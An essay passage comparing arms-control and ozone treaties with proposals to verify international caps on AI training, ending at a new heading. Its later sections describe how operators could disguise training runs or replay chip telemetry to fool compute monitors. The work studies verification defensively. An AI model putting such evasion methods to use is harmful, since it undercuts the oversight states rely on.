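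American and Soviet negotiators had more success with missiles, which are large and few. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each side counted the other's silos by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, so neither had to let in inspectors.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole category of land-based missiles, with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites could miss. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five:

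(3 × 20) + (5 × 15) + (5 × 10) = 185 inspections per side

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. By the American account, flight tests had begun in the late 2000s. Russia denied the accusation, and the treaty ended in 2019.

New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and together they made 328 in total. They also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons. The warheads on a missile stayed covered while inspectors counted them, which hid their design.

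The United States and Russia extended New START for five years in 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts. By then the pandemic had halted inspections, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, citing Western sanctions over its war in Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, which left the two largest nuclear arsenals without an agreed limit. Its good inspection terms had made cheating hard but could not ensure that either government would want another treaty.

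### Why states refuse inspectors

A government that intends to comply with a weapons ban may still have good reasons to keep inspectors out, because monitoring that shows whether it is complying may also show a rival how to attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use this trade-off between transparency and security to explain why rivals seldom agree to stop arms races, even though the races are expensive and enough inspectors could reveal almost any cheating.

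They set this out in a mathematical model of two states. Leaving aside the discount for future gains, the state that might arm will keep its promise without inspectors if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, G is the gain from having the weapon rather than being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because in the model a finished weapon becomes known at once.

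With the invented values λ = 0.2, G = 100, k = 2 and S = 40, the temptation to cheat is 18. If spies alone would detect 10% of efforts, the expected loss is 0.28 × 40 = 11.2, which is below the temptation, so the deal fails. Inspectors who raise detection to 60% would increase the expected loss to 0.68 × 40 = 27.2, which is enough to deter cheating.

But the inspectors also learn things that would help their own government in a war, and that government will want more in return for staying at peace. Suppose this cuts the available reward from 40 to 25. The expected loss from cheating falls to 17, and the deal fails again, even though the inspectors are as good at catching cheating as before.

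Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet he obstructed inspectors' visits to his palaces and to the office that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials discussed the danger this posed. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

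Between the world wars, Britain rejected inspection of its land and air forces for fear of revealing their weakness. The navy minister worried that visitors would see the "bareness of the cupboard" and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count because they took years to build in open yards.

The negotiators of the INF Treaty overcame the trade-off between verification and secrecy by narrowing the inspections. The United States first demanded access "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final terms gave each side continuous access to the gates of one of the other's missile plants. At the Soviet plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders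 had meanwhile decided that their generals' secrecy served more to hide incompetence than to protect military secrets.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state complies. This is roughly what the OPCW does, though a rival can penetrate such a body, as happened in Iraq. Better sensors also help, because a state that can watch from outside needs less access.

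### Telling weapons from civilian goods

This trade-off fits the American objections of 2001 well, but it doesn't explain why chemical factories accepted inspectors and biological laboratories did not. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) look for an explanation in how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and in how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread.

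They applied this test to 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period.

| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits are easiest to agree | Warships and most conventional arms: limits rely on intelligence or restricted visits |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear material and chemical weapons: states accept close inspection | Biotechnology since the 1950s, cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

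Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". Biotechnology belongs there because the same skills are used to make medicines and weapons. According to *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union*, Soviet scientists made anthrax vaccine strains resistant to antibiotics so that doctors could give patients the vaccine and the drugs together. The same technique would make infections from a weapon harder to treat. The BWC is the only treaty in this group, and Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because it lacks verification. Chemical weapons fall outside the dead zone because few military units handle them, though the chemical industry is vast and lobbied to limit the CWC's inspections.

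The need for inspection can change as a weapon becomes easier or harder to distinguish from civilian technology. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos, and the United States stopped asking for inspectors. With satellites, the distinction became harder to draw. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American space shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon because a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one.

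Coe and Vaynman attribute the 1972 missile agreement to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the visible difference between rockets and missiles. Both changes happened in the same few years, so we can't tell from this case which explanation is right. Vaynman and Volpe's evidence is also limited because they classified the technologies themselves, and only five fall in the dead zone.

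### Where AI falls

AI scores badly on both scales. A model that plans deliveries may be able to plan military supplies with little change, and the building that houses it doesn't reveal which it is doing. AI is also spreading through almost every industry and branch of the armed forces, so an inspector who examined a model's code could learn about much else. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control its military use to fail. They suggest that states limit behaviour instead, since others can observe an attack without inspecting the attacker's computers. But states can then react only after the damage is done, so limits on behaviour are a poor remedy for superintelligence.

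However, their test concerns the line between military and civilian uses, and several AI red lines don't depend on it. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid a very large training run whether an army or a hospital ordered it. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option in a footnote, where they note that the powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to tell tractor factories from tank factories. Giving up all vehicles would have been an absurd sacrifice. Giving up the largest AI models would also be a big sacrifice, but only a few companies train them, and their data centres are easier to find than a germ laboratory.

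Even then, the disclosure problem would remain, as Anthropic's redactions during METR's assessment suggest. Whether an AI ban would resemble the biological weapons ban, which has no inspections, or come closer to the chemical weapons ban, which has them, therefore depends partly on whether engineers can build an equivalent of the sensor at the missile plant.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays from Perry World House and RAND. Its contributors mostly share the doubts about treaties but disagree about what makes the race dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the main risk is a long period of uncertainty about rivals' progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments neglect safety, and he wants baseline standards with verification.

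In their essay in the collection, Vaynman and Volpe reject an "IAEA for AI". States let nuclear inspectors in because inspecting a power station reveals little about a country's forces, but inspecting its AI would reveal more. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware or watermarking it. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets.

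This positive agreement could make later limits possible, as silos did for missiles. But a government could deceive its rivals by leaving the watermark off, and they would need a way to detect this. The agreement would also do nothing about dangerous civilian systems.

### Talking with China and signing nothing

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes talks about AI but opposes any binding limit. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published in May 2026, a week before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, cites two earlier treaties as warnings. Japan announced its withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, after its rivals had planned their fleets around the treaty for years. The Soviet Union stayed in the BWC and cheated. The institute argues that an AI treaty would be open to both dangers, because a lawful research programme looks like an unlawful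 one and "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage".

The naval example does not support this argument well. The institute blames both failures on weak verification and light consequences for cheating, but Coe and Vaynman show that the powers could check battleships without inspectors. The treaty also held down spending on large warships for over a decade. Japan left openly, which freed the other powers to build as they liked.

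The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a better warning, but it did not disarm the United States, which had given up biological weapons three years earlier for its own reasons. The treaty let the Soviet Union appear to have given them up while it kept developing them. A country that complied with a ban on advanced AI would give up much more, because no leading government regards AI as useless. The institute is right that a model's parameter count is a poor measure of its ability. Training compute is a closer equivalent to naval tonnage, though an imperfect one.

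The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the United States is reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents stop. The INF Treaty gives this some support, since the United States stayed in it for five years after accusing Russia of violating it. But the United States made that accusation publicly and eventually left the treaty.

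The Global Call's organisers cite the Cold War treaties as evidence that rivals can agree. An analysis on the defence policy website War on the Rocks also finds arms control possible in tense times, and argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Cold War rivals did sign treaties, but their record of compliance is less encouraging, since the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. The INF Treaty is a better precedent, because enemies signed it and then watched each other destroy the missiles.

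The timing of negotiations may matter as much as the hostility between the parties. Jane Vaynman argues in her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, introduced on New Books Network, that political change inside a country, such as a new leader or unrest, can create uncertainty that makes arms control possible. The INF Treaty was signed less than three years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. If she is right, negotiators may have only a short time to reach an agreement, and they would do better with inspection terms already worked out.

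## The Montreal Protocol: a ban paired with paid-for substitutes

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, paired its ban with help that poorer countries wanted, whereas the treaties on biological and chemical weapons promised peaceful cooperation that few members would have missed. The protocol phases out chemicals that destroy ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam.

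The treaty has 198 parties, including every member of the UN. They have phased out 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers, or about 1.8 million tonnes weighted by how much each damages ozone, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. If they keep complying, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. States gave up chemicals that were still in demand, since world production of CFCs was growing when they signed.

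### How the limits tightened

The treaty limits what each country produces and consumes, not what it emits, so old refrigerators may go on leaking. Governments can work out their consumption from factory and customs records:

consumption = production + imports − exports

When countries add up their CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, they leave out any that are destroyed or used up in making other chemicals. They weight the rest by how much ozone each destroys compared with CFC-11, so a tonne of CFC-115 counts as 0.6 tonnes. Because the limit applies to the weighted total, a country can meet it by first cutting whichever CFCs it finds easiest to replace.

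In 1987 the richer countries agreed only to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. Eos' *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol* counts six rounds of tightening between 1990 and 2007, which turned partial cuts into full phase-outs and then brought the dates forward. The schedule for the main CFCs became:

| From | Richer countries, as a share of their 1986 level | Developing countries, as a share of their 1995–1997 average |
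|---|---|---|
| Mid-1989 | 100% | No percentage limit yet |
| 1994 | 25% | No percentage limit yet |
| 1996 | 0 | No percentage limit yet |
| Mid-1999 | 0 | 100% |
| 2005 | 0 | 50% |
| 2007 | 0 | 15% |
| 2010 | 0 | 0 |

The ban is slightly weaker than a strict red line because the parties may still permit uses they agree are essential, as they did for years with asthma inhalers.

The parties tightened limits quickly because of an unusual rule in the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. They can lower the limit on any listed chemical without a new treaty, and the decision binds all of them after six months. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. In July 2026, when a disputed committee seat threatened to force a vote,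 the Ozone Secretariat told the parties that they had never failed to reach consensus. MIRI's draft AI treaty would also need regular reductions in its limits, but either the United States or China could block one.

### Judging which substitutes were ready

The parties review the limits at least every four years. Before each review they convene panels of experts on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, as the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* explains. The panels advise the parties, who make the decisions. Engineers from the affected industries do much of the technical work. They consider each use separately, because a replacement that suits an office fire extinguisher may be too heavy for an aircraft. Some of these engineers had a conflict of interest because they worked for companies with money at stake, but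 they knew things that officials did not, and rivals on the same committee could challenge exaggerated claims.

Some of the substitutes were harmful too. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then replaced those with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none. But HFCs can be thousands of times as potent as carbon dioxide at warming the climate, according to E&E News' *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*. At a 2016 meeting in Kigali, the parties agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80% over about three decades. They could change course because the treaty had never promised anyone a particular substitute, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty had specifically promised peaceful nuclear explosions.

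### The fund and the trade limits

China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol at first. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, and the 1987 text offered developing countries a ten-year delay and technical assistance but no fund. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, and both countries joined within two years. The fund pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes. If a refrigerator factory needed $900,000 of new equipment and $200,000 more for materials but saved $100,000 on energy (invented figures), the fund would pay it $1 million. Richer and developing countries hold equal numbers of seats on the committee that spends the money.

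The fund makes the treaty a fully paired agreement, because enforcement of the limits depends partly on delivery of the money. If a developing country cannot meet its limits because the promised money has not arrived, it may notify the other parties, who may not start non-compliance proceedings against it while they consider the case. The nuclear treaty and the weapons bans give members no similar protection when promised help does not arrive.

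Donors had paid in nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023. Later that year the parties agreed on just under $1 billion more, the largest replenishment so far, according to IISD's *Ozone Cultivates Synergies to Tackle Environmental Challenges*. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 they agreed on only $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. The treaty's experts had estimated that at least $1.2 billion was needed. Most of the remaining work concerns HCFCs and HFCs, so the shortfall threatens the climate more than the ozone layer.

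The treaty also bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, and members agreed to stop importing products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. A non-member can avoid these restrictions by showing that it keeps to the treaty's limits. Only 46 countries ratified at first, but they included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Staying out therefore meant losing both suppliers and customers, and the loss grew with each country that joined. The threat seems to have persuaded South Korea, a large exporter of electrical goods, to join in 1992. MIRI's draft would similarly deny chips to non-members, but with no exemption for those that comply.

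Members that miss their targets are treated more gently. They get a chance to catch up, often with more money or technical help, and those that keep missing their targets risk losing aid and facing import bans. *Humanity healed the ozone hole* (Bagenstose, 2022) reports that the parties can also suspend a member but have never done so. When Russia warned in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for CFCs, other countries paid to close its plants while the parties restricted its exports. Russia stopped producing CFCs in 2000.

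### How scientists caught the CFC-11 cheats

Each party reports its production every year, but the treaty has no inspectors. By 2010 the reports showed almost no new CFC-11 for uses the treaty controls. Scientists can check this independently, because CFC-11 has no natural source and they know roughly how much of it sunlight destroys each year:

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount in the air

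In the mid-2010s, sunlight was destroying about 95,000 tonnes a year, but the total in the air was falling by only about 25,000. Emissions must therefore have been about 70,000 tonnes a year.

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000), or a quarter, since 2012. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain a sudden rise. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a new source in the north. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan, combined with wind models, to trace roughly half of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Meanwhile, investigators from a campaign group had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than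 the legal alternatives.

China raided factories and tightened its controls. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, which more than reversed the increase. The increase probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

Foreign scientists traced part of the rise in CFC emissions to China without entering the country, and the episode is often described as a triumph of verification. But the cheating had gone on for about five years before anyone reported it. Nobody located the source of the rest of the rise, partly because few monitoring stations cover places such as India, Africa and South America. The protocol's fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants, but paying the government did not stop small firms from cheating when a substitute cost more.

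These gaps remain. In November 2026 the parties could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. They also discussed HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas whose measured emissions do not match what countries report. They encouraged members to share data voluntarily and asked for more analysis.

### A review of 224 studies

Most treaties have a poorer record. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of the statistical evidence in August 2022. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies, as Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine. These covered outcomes as different as pollution and child labour, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by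 its standard error.

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice linked to success was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

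The evidence on enforcement is limited. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that only two of the five environmental treaties in the analysis had enforcement mechanisms, and that none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security did. The finding outside trade and finance therefore rests on two treaties, which may have succeeded for other reasons. Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

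The method has other limits. A Z-statistic depends on both the size of an effect and how precisely researchers measured it, so a small effect in a large sample can have a higher Z-statistic than a large one in a small sample. Governments also choose which treaties to join, and repressive ones may sign a human-rights treaty for the diplomatic credit. A treaty that every country has joined is especially hard to study this way, because no non-members are left for comparison.

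The Montreal Protocol fits the finding on enforcement, since it has trade restrictions and can cut off aid, but otherwise it looks like a treaty that should have failed. The review found that agreements from UN bodies did worse than those from economic organisations, and that effects seemed to weaken as more countries took part in the negotiations. The protocol came out of a UN agency and has nearly 200 members. The review also found stronger effects at signing than after ratification, whereas the protocol's parties did most of their tightening later. Its success shows that a large environmental treaty can work, but negotiators should not treat it as the usual result.

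### Which of its advantages AI shares

Scher mentions the treaty as a precedent for halting superintelligence, but warns that AI is much more valuable. He compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the gap, because the CFC figure appears to be a year's sales, while the Nvidia figure is the value of a whole company. Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025 were about $130 billion, or 13 times his figure for CFCs, without adjusting for inflation. The larger difference is that governments expect AI, unlike CFCs, to give them a military advantage.

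AI resembles CFCs in having few suppliers. About twenty companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Scher estimates that about three factories make the main processors for AI chips. Chip production should be even easier to control than CFC production, because a small firm could make CFC-11 in a simple plant, as the Chinese case suggests, but could not make an advanced chip. However, the chemical companies had more reason to welcome a ban than an AI company that expects enormous profits from AGI, because they could sell replacements to the same customers, often at higher prices. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

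Unlike new CFC-11, a forbidden training run can't be detected in the air. Scher notes that large data centres do have visible signs, since a single H100 chip uses about as much electricity as a home and a centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. But high electricity use is weaker evidence of a violation than new CFC-11 was, because electricity has many innocent uses and new CFC-11 had almost none. Even one breach of a ban on superintelligence might also be too many, whereas the ozone layer could tolerate five years of modest cheating.

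### Whether AI has a substitute

For some uses, replacing CFCs was easy. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon told Bagenstose that Americans switched from spray deodorants to roll-ons. Refrigeration was harder. In 1987 nobody sold the HFC that later replaced CFCs in most refrigerators, and manufacturers still had to test its safety and find lubricants that worked with it. Companies had cut back their research in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and revived it when the threat of regulation returned. A credible limit on advanced AI might likewise encourage companies to develop a substitute, so the lack of a ready one is not a decisive objection to a limit.

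Narrow systems are already good substitutes for some purposes. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins for biologists without being able to plan or write software. The tool AI that Aguirre proposes could serve more purposes. But many people use general models because a single system can handle tasks they did not foresee, and a collection of narrow tools would be less convenient.

For automated AI research, there may be no substitute. Chemists could change the refrigerant molecule and keep the cooling, because buyers had no use for the chlorine it released into the upper atmosphere. But a government that wants AI to replace its researchers wants the autonomy and generality that make the system dangerous. Scher similarly says that more powerful AI is directly more dangerous.

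Partly replacing general AI models with narrow tools would also achieve less than partly replacing CFCs did. Factories that replaced 90% of their CFCs prevented roughly 90% of the new damage. If narrow tools took over 90% of the work that general models do, a company could still train a dangerous general model for the rest. The switch might still help by reducing the income that pays for such training.

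## Verifying a training limit and verifying a promise about direction

Scientists could detect CFC-11 in the air, but nobody can detect a training run that way, so states that agree to limit AI training have to find the chips and monitor them. An example of such a limit is the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on any training run in MIRI's draft treaty. A promise to steer AI research in a better direction, such as the pledge the IDAIS scientists asked for to spend a third of AI research money on safety, is hard to check for different reasons.

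### How quickly a state could break the cap

Suppose a state has declared a data centre with 10,000 H100s and says it uses them only to run existing models for customers. It then secretly starts to train a new model. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip:

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

An inspector who comes once a month could visit on the 1st, miss a training run that lasts from the 2nd to the 5th, and return to find the chips serving customers again. Records or staff might still reveal the run, but by then the model exists and its owner can copy it. Monthly visits can therefore expose a breach at such a site but can't prevent one. The IAEA's one-month target suits plutonium because a state that diverts it still has to turn it into a bomb.

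How much time inspectors have depends on the cap as well as the number of chips.

| H100s in use | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 29 days |

Under MIRI's own assumptions about chip speed, these times would be less than half as long. MacAskill's threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to police, since even the owner of 100,000 chips would have to hide the training run through nine monthly inspections. A low cap covers more of the systems that might turn out to be dangerous, but it leaves inspectors very little time to detect a violation.

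Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed account of how inspectors might monitor chips. They aim to oversee projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A three-day run on 10,000 chips is much shorter, so a treaty with MIRI's cap would need faster checks.

### Counting and locating the chips

Each state would first declare its AI chips, including their locations and uses. The other parties would then try to verify that the declaration is complete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers are learning to spread one training run across many buildings. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and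 installing cameras to check that none are removed.

Chips bought before the treaty are the weak point in verifying a training limit. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who use these data in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. One per cent of those, about 10,000 chips, would be enough for the three-day run.

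Satellites can help find large data centres. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which look out of place on such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One researcher's image classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single study using public images, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a state that tried to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, could break the cap in three days.

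Chips can easily go missing through smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, who with two colleagues had compared five kinds of location check. They found that only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

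In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated in 2024 that a ping-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

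The method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. A rival government may also distrust the chip's maker. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, American proposals to track exported chips seem to have led Chinese authorities to question the security of Nvidia's products. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or back doors. A treaty that relied on reports from American chips would require China to accept that assurance.

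### Monitoring what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must determine whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide evidence independently. The last column of the table combines their assessment with later work.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
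|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a record of its own activity | Some versions are common, but owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips exchange | Designs exist, and the strongest need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters outside the chips record power use and other signals | Researchers have tested them on single chips and in simulations |
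| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Could start now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Could start now, perhaps without the other state's consent |

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most technical verification methods needed years of research. They thought engineers could design and test one exception, a secure processor that owners could add to existing chips, in under two years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimated that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. States would have to install special hardware and build a data centre, checked by both sides, where they could run tests on each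 other's secrets.

Several prototypes of the sensor layer appeared in 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current in five-second samples across 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished between training, running finished models and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip draws power differently while updating the model's weights.

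The researchers then disguised the training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, until they added a rule that raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

A chip's built-in counters provide similar information without an external probe. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these counters to identify training with about 98% accuracy, but detected it only 43% of the time under the hardest disguise. The operator's software also reads the counters, so a dishonest operator could replay old readings.

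Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded an operator's declared work and had a monitor flag everything else. The monitor caught all 188 hidden training episodes in the test, after a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But if an operator corrupts the original recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed. At the test's false alarm rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would also raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need an automatic way to dismiss nearly all of them.

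Putting one meter on the whole building would avoid much of that work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rise and fall in power, roughly once a second, that occurs when thousands of chips train together. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs using only two meter readings a second. The best disguise they found hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still exposed at least 87% of the runs. The disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267% in small experiments. If that held at full scale, the three-day run would take six to eleven days. However, all the power data came from a simulation, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could be mistaken for training.

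Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested older A100 chips and found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of a machine's capacity from a power meter. When inspectors could also repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions, the operator could hide at most about 6%. That would still be too much for MIRI's cap. At the H100's peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, 6% of the capacity of 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days.

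### Sampling and re-running the declared work

Inspectors can also check the operator's account of what the chips did. The operator commits to a record of every job as it happens, and the inspectors later choose some of the jobs at random and rerun them. If a result doesn't match the record, the record was false. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provides for both these reruns and continuous on-site checks.

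Random sampling makes this affordable, because inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator who misreports 0.1% of records, which 3,200 checks would expose with 96% confidence. The three-day run uses about a tenth of a month's chip time. If every record covers the same amount of chip time, misreporting the run would affect about 10% of the month's records, and about 30 checks would expose it with the same confidence.

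The operator must not be able to rewrite the records afterwards. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device on the cables between the data centre and the outside world, which would compute a short fingerprint of all the data passing through. The inspectors would receive only the fingerprints. If they later challenged a record, the operator would have to produce data that matched the fingerprint. The device would also make it hard to get a secret model out of the building, though it would not prevent anyone from training one inside. Nobody has built one, but the team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months.

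Re-running somebody's work normally means seeing their code, data and model, which raises the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating the work on several different trusted machines, with memory wiping as one of the defences against leaks and evasion. Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown how both sides can inspect the code that performs a check. That code can be written to reveal only the answer, which avoids the risk that a human inspector may remember other things he saw.

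### People who know

Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects, and suggests copying the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for the informant's family might matter more than money in some countries.

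How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. If each of 200 employees independently had a 2% chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one would report it is 98%. With 20 employees, it is only 33%. These figures are invented, and they probably overstate the chance of a report, because a government running a secret project would choose people it trusted.

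For research limits, people may be the main source of evidence. Scher cites a finding that developing about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. At declared companies, he would add advance registration of research plans, AI systems that scan code for forbidden methods, and resident auditors like those at every American nuclear power station since 1978. The scanning would have to be hard to fool, and inspectors would need proof that it covered all the code.

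### From an alarm to a finding of breach

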